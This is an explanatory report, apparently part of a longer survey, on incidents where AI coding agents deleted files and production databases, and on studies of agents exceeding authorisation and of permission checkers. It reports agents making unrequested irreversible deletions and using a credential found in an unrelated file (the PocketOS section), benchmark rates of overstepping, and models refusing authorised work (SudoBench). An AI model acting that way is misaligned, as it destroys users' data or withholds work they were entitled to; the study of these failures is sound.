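In September 2026, a developer had Claude Code repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The work included rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions (Windows folder links) to the live project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live project's files through them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 files were deleted in 103 seconds. The deletion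 also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, and critics on Reddit pointed out that the developer had no remote backup. Both articles rely on a single Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A simple listing of the test folder with the Windows `dir` command would have shown that some of its contents were stored elsewhere, because `dir` labels junctions.

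*Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, a page by yurukusa, a developer of safety tools, lists an earlier GitHub issue of the same kind, in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and emptied `C:\Users`. On Linux, where the command is most common, `rm -rf` deletes a symbolic link but leaves the folder it points to. An agent could therefore know that a folder contained links and still expect the command to be safe.

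The same page lists a loss from April 2026 that looks similar but had a different cause. Claude moved about 1,500 files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder. The delete command worked as usual, but Claude had lost track of where it had put the files.

### Shorthand for the home folder

On Linux and macOS, the shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a path with the path of the user's home folder. It doesn't replace a quoted `~`, and neither do many programs that receive the `~` directly.

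Docker, a software company that sells sandboxes for agents, describes a GitHub issue from November 2025 in which Claude Code created a folder whose name was literally `~`, probably because it expected the symbol to expand to the path of the user's home folder and it didn't. Later, Claude Code tried to remove the new folder with `rm -rf ~`. This time the shell did expand the symbol, and the command deleted the user's home folder. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right one.

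A better-known loss followed in December, when a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items were folders in the repository, and the last was the user's home folder. The programmer Simon Willison published Claude's later explanation, based on the log, that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally" (Willison, 2025). The log can't show why the agent added it. The agent may have been trying to remove another folder literally named `~`, or it may have copied a pattern from elsewhere. Only the first would be a mistake about how the shell interprets `~`.

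#### GPT-5.6 and `$HOME`

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while running in Codex. One of them, the company founder Matt Shumer, lost almost everything on a Mac. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, later wrote that most of the deletions occurred when the user had enabled full access, with no sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

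`$HOME` is a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and many programs use it to decide where to keep their settings. Pointing it somewhere temporary is a common way to run a program without touching the real settings. Sottiaux does not explain how the change went wrong, but there is an easy way for it to happen, as in this invented example:

```bash
HOME=/tmp/trial ./run-tests    # the change applies to this command only
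rm -rf "$HOME"                 # $HOME is the real home folder again
```

An agent that expected the first line to change `$HOME` permanently would expect the second to delete `/tmp/trial`. The same mistake can happen if the agent changes the variable in one tool call and the harness starts a new shell for the next. Printing `$HOME` before the deletion would reveal the error. Using a new variable name would too, because an empty or undefined variable doesn't point to the user's files in a command like this one.

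The account is stronger evidence than a user's report because OpenAI had investigated several cases. But it covers only "a handful of reports", and not all the July losses fit it. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model decided to run destructive tests. That sounds closer to the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent reached live data with a credential it had found.

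### Agents that work on a user's desktop

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Soon afterward, the investor Nick Davidov used it to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. According to Docker, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which bypass the Trash, and Davidov recovered the photos only because Apple's iCloud still had copies, which it keeps for 30 days.

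Docker's account doesn't include the agent's commands or reasoning. The agent may have used a wrong path, mistaken the folder for temporary files, or ignored the limit on its permission. The case shows what a desktop agent can destroy, but it is not good evidence of a mistaken expectation about a tool. An agent would be making that kind of mistake if it assumed that a folder deleted with `rm` could be recovered, as a folder dragged to the Trash usually can, but nothing in the account shows that this agent did so.

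The case also provides little evidence about how agents treat buttons and menus, because the deletion went through a terminal. An agent that clicks on a screen usually has even less information than one that calls a tool, since a button has a label but often no description. A proper test would keep a control's label but change its effect, for example by making a button marked "Archive" delete instead. Researchers could then compare how the agent behaves when the label is wrong and when it is accurate, as Lv and colleagues did with the adult-price tool in the OpenAgent study.

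### Agent errors and harness faults

In the June case, the model wrote the faulty quotes, which already appear in Cursor's stored copy of the command. PowerShell and `cmd` then followed their normal rules. Several of the users who lost a drive nevertheless blamed a bug in Cursor or Codex. Li and colleagues found both kinds of cause when they looked for incidents to base their tasks on. Of the 34 public reports they read in full, they attributed 17 to commands the model had written and 10 to faults in the product, and set aside the other seven. They chose the reports for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is.

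The harness let the commands run. In June, Cursor recorded the user's approval for deleting a single file, but it ran the command that emptied the drive without asking, because the user had turned on automatic approval. Cursor has a File-Deletion Protection setting, but a staff member replied that it mainly catches `rm`. In another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, staff acknowledged that the protections miss some quoting variants and gave no date for a fix.

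Cursor recommends asking for approval before every shell command. One user objected that people who see constant prompts stop reading them, and Cursor's staff agreed that asking only about destructive commands would be better. Even people who read the prompt could miss the danger in the July command, which names one temporary folder. They would have to work through PowerShell's rules to see that it deletes a drive. Claude Code's approval system didn't prevent a similar loss in October 2025. Docker reports that the developer Mike Wolak had left it switched on when the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root of his Linux system. Anthropic labelled Wolak's report a security bug.

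In the Mythic Society's case, the harness made the agent's mistake worse. The agent noticed the deletion and tried to stop it, but a safety classifier blocked two of its attempts as interference with the user's work. The director shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The CyberSec Guru writes that by early September the director had received no reply from a human at Anthropic.

One loss may have involved no mistake by an agent. A post from September 2026 in the Codex thread describes a Mac whose Documents folder emptied the day its owner installed the app. The agent was working in a sandbox, and its log contains no command that deletes anything in Documents. The Trash changed five seconds before the first session began. The poster suspects a fault in the app's setup, which would fit the timing, but no one from OpenAI had confirmed this in the thread.

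OpenAI responded to the Windows losses on 19 March 2026 by adding safety rules to the descriptions of Codex's shell tools, which the model reads (iceweasel-oai, 2026, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands*). Under these rules, the model should use a single shell from start to finish, prefer PowerShell's own commands with `-LiteralPath`, and check the full path before any recursive deletion. This is sound advice for the quoting failure, and a model that followed it would never have written the July command. But it relies on the model to apply the rules each time, and the user who lost the workspace around `qa,comma` had argued that such rules belonged in the agent's training and built-in behaviour. People have continued to report losses with Codex, but without the commands it is impossible to tell whether the agents broke the new rules.

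Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an automated summary, reports that OpenAI responded to the `$HOME` deletions with an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter checks on high-risk deletions, and additional safety training. The instruction addresses one mistake, but a check that works out the final path before anything runs could also catch deletions misdirected by a misread quote or a junction.

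## A credential assumed to reach only the staging system

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was working on PocketOS's staging system, a copy for trying out changes, but the data it deleted belonged to production, the system customers were using. Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage, hosted the data. The tool did what its name suggests, and no shell misinterpreted the command.

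The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted on X the day after the incident. Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and he gives 23 April as the day before it, so the date was Friday 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it happened on a Saturday.

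### One request, nine seconds

Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for the storage attached to a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a credential for Railway's API and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web domains.
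4. It sent Railway a single request containing this operation:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The call took nine seconds. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

Deleting storage is a common way to fix a credential problem on a test system. When the database program PostgreSQL runs in a container, it usually takes its password from the settings only once, when it first creates its data files. If someone changes the setting later, the new password won't match the one the database uses. Deleting the files makes the database start again with the new password. Crane doesn't say what kind of mismatch the agent met, but it may have been this one. If so, the agent was using a fix that is harmless as long as the data is disposable.

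On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were still paying for it but no longer had accounts in its database.

### How far the credential reached

Railway's API accepts three main kinds of credential, as Railway's *Public API* explains.

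| Credential | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment, such as staging, in one project |

The agent had found an account credential. Crane wrote that Railway's credentials could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that Railway already had project credentials, which can be limited by environment. Crane seems to have been right about operations, since Railway lists no way to limit any of its three kinds of credential to a task such as managing domains.

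A project credential might not have saved the database either. Custom domains usually belong to the live site, so PocketOS would probably have needed a project credential for production. Nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a credential could manage domains but not delete a volume.

Other services divide access more finely. The payment company Stripe issues separate test and live keys, so a program that holds only the test key can't charge a real card. The security vendor Mondoo points out that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms can limit a credential to particular resources and actions. Railway also encourages customers to keep separate credentials for each environment, and its *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* states that staging credentials never give access to production data.

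Someone used to this arrangement will expect a credential that works in staging to work only there, but an account credential also works everywhere else. Even so, the agent had little reason to rely on the convention, because it applies to credentials from staging's own settings and this one came from an unrelated file.

Crane hadn't known how far the credential reached either. He wrote that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating credentials didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with too much access. Other customers were confused too. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, on Railway's forum, jjao admitted not realising that workspace and account credentials were different. Another customer, pascal, wanted a limited credential but couldn't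 get it to work, and someone replied suggesting an account credential instead.

### What the volume's ID covered

Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguished between a volume and a volume instance, which is a volume in one environment. Deleting a volume permanently removed all its data. The agent's request contained a volume ID but no reference to an environment.

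One ID may therefore have covered both staging and production. This fits a forum reply in damienen's *Volume Limit Counting Issue*, which explains that Railway doesn't count a service's volumes separately for each environment. In that case, the agent could have correctly taken the ID from staging and still destroyed the production data. Alternatively, the ID may have belonged to a production volume that the agent mistook for a staging one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which happened.

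People find this confusing too. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, serendipity-sws describes a leftover staging database that shared its service with the production database. The customer asked whether deleting the leftover would also delete the production one. A Railway employee replied that deleting the service from its own settings removes it from one environment, while deleting it from a page in the project's settings removes it from all of them. The customer had much the same doubt that should have stopped the agent, and asked before deleting anything.

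The agent could have checked the credential's reach without asking anyone. Railway's API has read-only requests that list a project's volumes and show the details of a volume in a given environment. Another request returns the user's name and email address but doesn't work with workspace or project credentials, so a successful response would have strongly suggested that the credential covered the whole account. The agent's own request sent the credential in a header that, according to Railway's current documentation, project credentials don't use. If that was also true in April, a credential that worked in that header could not have been limited to a single environment.

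### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and treats its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's ID, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text based on the conversation, which by then includes the command, the news of the deletion and the question. It can't look back at the computation that produced the command, only at whatever reasoning it wrote down at the time. An agent that had never considered how far the deletion would reach could give the same explanation, because it fits what the agent has since learned.

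The agent's instructions may also have influenced the wording. The agent begins its explanation by quoting a rule against guessing, in capital letters, and continues "that's exactly what I did". An agent with that rule in its prompt is likely to describe almost any mistake as a guess. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot supplied some of them.

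Readers could test parts of the explanation against a full log. It would show whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, and might include what the agent said beforehand about what it expected the call to do. Crane's post includes the command and the explanation, but not the log.

The agent's actions support some conclusions about what it intended and expected. It went looking for a credential, so it evidently lacked one that would do the job. It called `volumeDelete`, so it meant to delete a volume. It probably didn't expect to destroy production, since that would not have helped it repair staging. But it may have expected the deletion to stay within staging, mistaken one volume for another, or never considered production. A clear label on the volume would help an agent that had mixed up two volumes, but it would do little for one that had the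 right volume and misunderstood what deleting it would do.

Abdelwahab's more general explanation is that agents often don't know the difference between production and staging, or misunderstand it. That is plausible, but his only evidence about this agent is what it did.

### Who was responsible

The agent can be faulted whatever it believed, because it took a credential that nobody had given it for the task and used it for a permanent deletion that nobody had requested. The credential's owner had also misjudged what it could access, and Railway's API didn't indicate that the volume held production data. These facts excuse the agent's wrong belief about the volume, but not its decision to act on that belief without checking.

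Cursor advertised protection against this kind of loss. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments, and he had added safety rules of his own. But the rule against destructive actions that the agent later quoted refers to Git commands, so it covered a Railway volume only by analogy. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Cursor's best defence is probably that a harness receives only an ID and a credential, which don't show whether the data is live. But the harness could have asked for approval before any request containing `volumeDelete`. Crane doesn't say whether he had turned such approvals off.

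Crane argued that a single request should not be able to destroy a production volume, that backups should not be stored in the volume they protect, and that Railway was promoting its API to users of AI agents despite these problems. He had some support from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Before the incident, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had announced that customers could undo the deletion of a volume for 48 hours. That was true in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing services, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. A customer had also raised the danger to backups well before the incident, in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

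Railway replied that the API did what its users rely on it to do. Automated deployment scripts send a request with a valid credential and expect the API to carry it out, with no one there to type a confirmation. Narrower credentials were available, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's new MCP server for agents was also safer than Crane suggested. According to Abdelwahab, it uses short-lived credentials, limited to the projects the user selects, and offers a fixed set of tools. Cooper's other argument, that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", is less convincing, because ten days earlier Railway's API guide still showed customers how to delete volumes.

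PocketOS left a powerful credential where an agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane answers that he was using a leading model in a popular tool with explicit safety rules, as the vendors recommend, and that nobody had told him what the credential could do. This is a good answer about the credential, but it doesn't justify having no recent outside backup, because a company can lose a volume in many ways that involve neither an agent nor a credential.

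The missing delay is the hardest part to defend. Railway already considered a delay necessary when a person clicked a button to delete something, and a delay would have made this deletion reversible whatever the agent's reasoning.

### Recovery and repairs

On Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib reports that Cooper contacted him on Sunday and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back. The loss of three months of data described in many early reports was therefore temporary, but the rental firms had spent a weekend working without their records.

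Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who haven't set up their own. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", which suggests they might have survived. He doesn't say which backups Railway used.

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours. It also delayed deleting the volumes' backups. The company promised to make the reach of each credential clearer, and it now instructs agents to choose the narrowest credential that will do the job.

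The 48-hour delay applies when someone deletes a volume, but not when someone wipes it. A reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) explained this to a customer who had asked for help in May after accidentally replacing a production volume. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### A production database used as scratch space

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a developer lost a live database to an agent running Claude Opus 5. In the Reddit account it quotes, the developer says Claude wiped the whole database within ten minutes, which the weaker models used earlier on the same project had never done.

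*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) gives more detail. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that records each change to that structure in a file called a migration. To work out what structure the migrations should produce, Prisma replays them in a disposable "shadow database", which it empties first.

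The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the production database's address as `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused the live system with a test one. The command fits that explanation, but the agent could instead have misunderstood the tool. In Git and many other programs, `diff` compares two things and changes neither, so an agent could have knowingly supplied the production address, expecting Prisma only to read the database. In either case, Prisma's documentation would have exposed the danger, because it warns that using a database's own address for the shadow database might delete all its data. The agent could also have created an empty local database to use as the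 shadow database.

Unlike Crane, this developer had knowingly given the agent access to production. The agent also reported the loss without being asked. It first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. These messages are good evidence that the agent noticed the loss quickly, but they don't show what it had expected the command to do. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of its contents from backups and other sources.

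Writing for Prisma's maker, Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses "aren't really agent failures", because the tools make it so easy to destroy data. Prisma emptied shadow databases without asking for confirmation, so one address in the wrong place was enough to erase the wrong database. Version 8 plans its migrations without a shadow database and has no command for resetting one. Madden was promoting a new product, but the change does prevent this particular mistake, whatever the agent believes. Madden acknowledges that it doesn't protect a database from an agent that holds its credentials and bypasses Prisma. To address this, the company proposes a service that runs migrations for the agent, so that the agent never needs permission to modify the production database.

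## Permission rules that an agent has to interpret

A credential determines which requests a service will accept, but the agent has to infer which of those requests the user wants it to make, based on the user's instructions and any rules it can see.

### Ability, credential and authorisation

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily lost nothing important because the deleted emails were promotions, but she had asked only for suggestions.

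The agent is able to delete an email if it has a tool that can send the deletion request. It holds a suitable credential if the mail service accepts that request. It is authorised if Emily asked for the deletion or agreed to it. Any one of these can be missing when the other two are present.

| Emily's request | Agent's tools | Credential allows | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest emails to delete | Search, delete | Reading, deleting | Authorisation |
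| Delete the promotions | Search, delete | Reading | Credential |
| Delete the promotions | Search | Reading, deleting | Ability |

An agent that lacks a credential gets an error from the service, and one that lacks the ability cannot make the call. If an agent lacks only authorisation, the call succeeds, and the agent may take that as a sign that it was allowed. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database lacked only authorisation.

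### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks. Each task lists actions that the agent can take in the test environment but that the user did not authorise. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three harnesses at two reasoning settings. They overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%).

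Most of these runs involved no attacker. The team also compared matched tasks in which the pressure to overstep came either from ordinary circumstances or from a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in material the agent reads. The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under injection (17.6%).

Vague requests make overstepping more likely. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of model and harness ran without asking for approval. They overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

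Agents went wrong most often when the target was unclear. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request gave a unique name, compared with 75.1% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents acted almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0%) as on contained ones (65.5%). An agent that weighed the possible damage from a wrong guess would have stopped to check more often on the production systems. However, the models were fairly small, and each task had only one accepted outcome, so some reasonable alternatives may have been counted as errors.

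Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on clearer requests that still gave them opportunities to do more than the user asked. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and a file named `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted `.env.old`, probably because the "old" in its name made it look disposable.

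The team also edited 76 scenarios to remove a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code then overstepped 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and in a broader set that varied other features too, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

The harness also affected how often agents overstepped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. A follow-up paper, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, though it steered runs towards scenarios that had already caused trouble. The harness again explained more of the variation than the model did (56% against 21%). But the highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands running GLM-5, so a harness with a low rate in one study may have a high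 rate with other models and tasks.

Asking the user may help agents stay within their limits. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area, but the tasks that prompted questions may also have had more obvious limits.

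### Stating the limits explicitly

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that approval often becomes a habit. In auto mode, a permission checker, usually a second language model, makes most of these decisions for the user. Like the agent, the checker has to work out what the user authorised.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files linked to a range of work tickets. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and an LLM-based permission checker approves. When the researchers add that the agent may delete only the user's own files, the checker blocks the same action.

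The study tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Qwen Code running Qwen 3.7 Max. The checkers ran on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each product attempted 128 operations tasks, which involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files and branches, and 244 banking and messaging cases that contained prompt injections. All 143 out-of-scope actions occurred in the operations tasks.

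The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions their own agents proposed. These rates don't necessarily show poor judgement, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output. A careful person with the same information could not have known those rules either. The agents and checkers had to guess what a user would normally mean, and the benchmark used a narrower meaning.

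The team then replayed the recorded actions, without carrying them out, and added one general statement of the limits to each request. For example, a statement might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belong to a given user and software component. The table shows percentages of the same actions before and after the team added these statements.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: before | After | Authorised actions blocked: before | After |
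|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had not simply become stricter. The Claude Code figures for out-of-scope actions are based on only 24 actions, and the Codex range covers two runs.

The team used the same checking procedure with nine models to compare limits with information about the target. This table shows the percentage of out-of-scope actions the models approved.

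| What the checker could see | Limits not stated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58 | 9 |
| Tool outputs as well | 62 | 2 |
| Target's current owner, status and so on as well | 59 | 1 |

A checker can take file ownership into account only if it has both a rule about ownership and information about who owns the file.

Using stronger models as checkers did not remove the need to state the limits. Codex and Qwen Code approved slightly more out-of-scope actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's approvals of such actions fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict whenever the harness requested a closer look, and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. On the injection tasks, the number of authorised actions that Claude Code blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

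When the agents had the limits from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs of the operations tasks. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached it in only 49%, up from 21%, partly because the harness denied its repeated attempts to write to a memory file.

The team derived the statements from the benchmark's answers, so these results show what agents can do when the limits are complete and correct. A real user would have to think of ownership, environment and component before the agent made a mistake. But eight general statements covered all the operations tasks, which suggests that a company could write down its usual limits once instead of adding them to every request.

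Even a written rule can leave room for interpretation. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that judge agents' actions, giving them either definitions of the rules alone or definitions with worked examples. One of the models, Perplexity Decider, caught 86.4% of violations with definitions alone and 98.5% with examples added, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

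### Refusing what the rules allow

An agent can also take a permission to cover too little. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but it is authorised in only one. In some pairs, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list, and the memo's author is either a verified colleague or an outsider whose identity the harness could not confirm. In others, the user's permissions differ. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the authorised request but not the unauthorised one.

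Without any information about authors or permissions, the two halves of each pair look identical, and the models passed 5.8% of pairs. When the harness labelled each document with its verified author and listed the relevant permissions, they passed 49%. Nearly all the improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. The models still failed to complete 37% of authorised ones, about the same share as before.

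The team examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and cited no permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when the harness had not indicated this. The first group resembles the mistakes that agents make with familiar tool names. Personnel files are usually off limits, and the model acted on that expectation even when the rules it was given allowed access. Other failures had more ordinary causes, such as running out of turns.

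The models erred in different directions. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones.

### Permissions with a condition on the arguments

Most permissions cover a tool or a folder in general terms and remain valid until someone withdraws them. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, propose a more exact kind for coding agents. A permission is a pair

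$$c = (e, \varphi), \qquad \varphi : \text{Args} \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\},$$

where $e$ is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and $\varphi$ is a condition on the arguments of a call. The permission covers a call if the tool's effect is $e$ and the arguments satisfy $\varphi$. The harness stores the permissions outside the conversation and blocks any call that none of them covers.

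Suppose an agent is working in the project folder `/home/ana/shop` and has one permission, to write to paths within that folder. The harness first works out the full path $\text{canon}(p)$ of the file $p$, then tests

$$\varphi(p) = \text{within}(\text{canon}(p),\ \text{/home/ana/shop}).$$

| Call | Full path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write `src/parser.py` | `/home/ana/shop/src/parser.py` | Runs |
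| Write `../notes.txt` | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Blocked, because the path is outside the folder |
| Run `rm src/parser.py` in a shell | Not tested | Blocked, because the effect is execution, not writing |

The last row could surprise an agent that expects write access to a folder to let it delete the files there by any means. That expectation is reasonable on an ordinary computer, where write access to a folder usually includes deletion. Under this scheme, the agent would need a separate permission for the shell command.

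The scheme also lets a harness divide permissions among several agents working on one task. For example, one agent can run the tests but not edit the source code, while another can edit it. Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repairs with planted instructions, using one model. The agents carried out the injected action in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 of 75 when they all shared a policy written for the task. They completed 68 repairs under each arrangement. Without restrictions, they completed 72 repairs but also carried out 47 injected actions.

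Runs took an average of 316 seconds, more than twice as long as with no restrictions, partly because blocked agents kept trying. The condition also applies only to the call itself, so the researchers recommend a sandbox to contain the effects of allowed commands.

### Permissions that lapse

A permission can also be right at one stage of a task and unnecessary at the next. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission when the subtask that justified it ends. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

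1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its tests.
2. It requests access to the serialization file. The task's rules allow this, so the harness issues temporary handles, references that the agent must use to read or edit the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file.
4. The tests pass. The harness withdraws the handles and removes them from the agent's list of options.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and the harness rejects the call.

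Suppose the agent notices a spelling mistake in the serialization file after the tests pass. An agent used to standing permissions would expect step 5 to work, since the same call worked a moment earlier. It might mistake the rejection for a fault and waste time repairing the file's access settings, or report that the file is locked. The correct response is to ask for permission again and explain the new reason. The agent can't extend the old permission by claiming that the subtask is unfinished, because the harness relies on events it can verify, such as the test result.

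Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks, but afterwards PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all 10. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often agents would misuse an old permission in practice.

When the harness kept displaying actions that the agent could not currently take, the number of blocked proposals over four tasks rose from 67 to 84. Removing an expired option from the list evidently prevents some mistakes, because the agent no longer has to remember that the permission has lapsed.

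### Enforcement and understanding

A harness can block unauthorised calls without relying on the model's judgement at the moment of the call, but it cannot make the model carry out a task it is allowed to do. Siu and colleagues calculated that if the harness blocked every unauthorised call in their test, the share of pairs passed would rise only from 49% to 63%, because the models would still decline authorised work.

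In Bouras and colleagues' system, a language model drafts the rules that the harness enforces. It works from the user's request and the names of the project's files, before any agent reads their contents. This protects the rules from injected text, but the model may misjudge what the task needs. In two of the seven failed repairs, the model had left out permission to edit the source code. The researchers had switched off user approval for the test, so nobody could correct the omission.

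For an operation such as deletion, a harness can check a path, an environment or an expiry time more reliably than a model can, but it can't work out whose files a user meant by "the stale ones". The user has to state that, or the agent has to ask. For reading and other easily reversed work, frequent blocks could do more harm than the mistakes they prevent.

The form of a block also affects how much legitimate work it stops. If an agent combines a requested change and an unrequested one in a single command, a reviewer that can only accept or refuse the whole command must block both to stop the unrequested change. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a planning model without tools describes its goal and a trusted model makes the tool calls. When the planner added unrequested work, this arrangement completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared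 with 16 of 30 for a reviewer that saw the planner's commands and goals. It did not reduce unauthorised actions, and the paper tested only one pair of models.

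## Documentation that agents saw and did not act on

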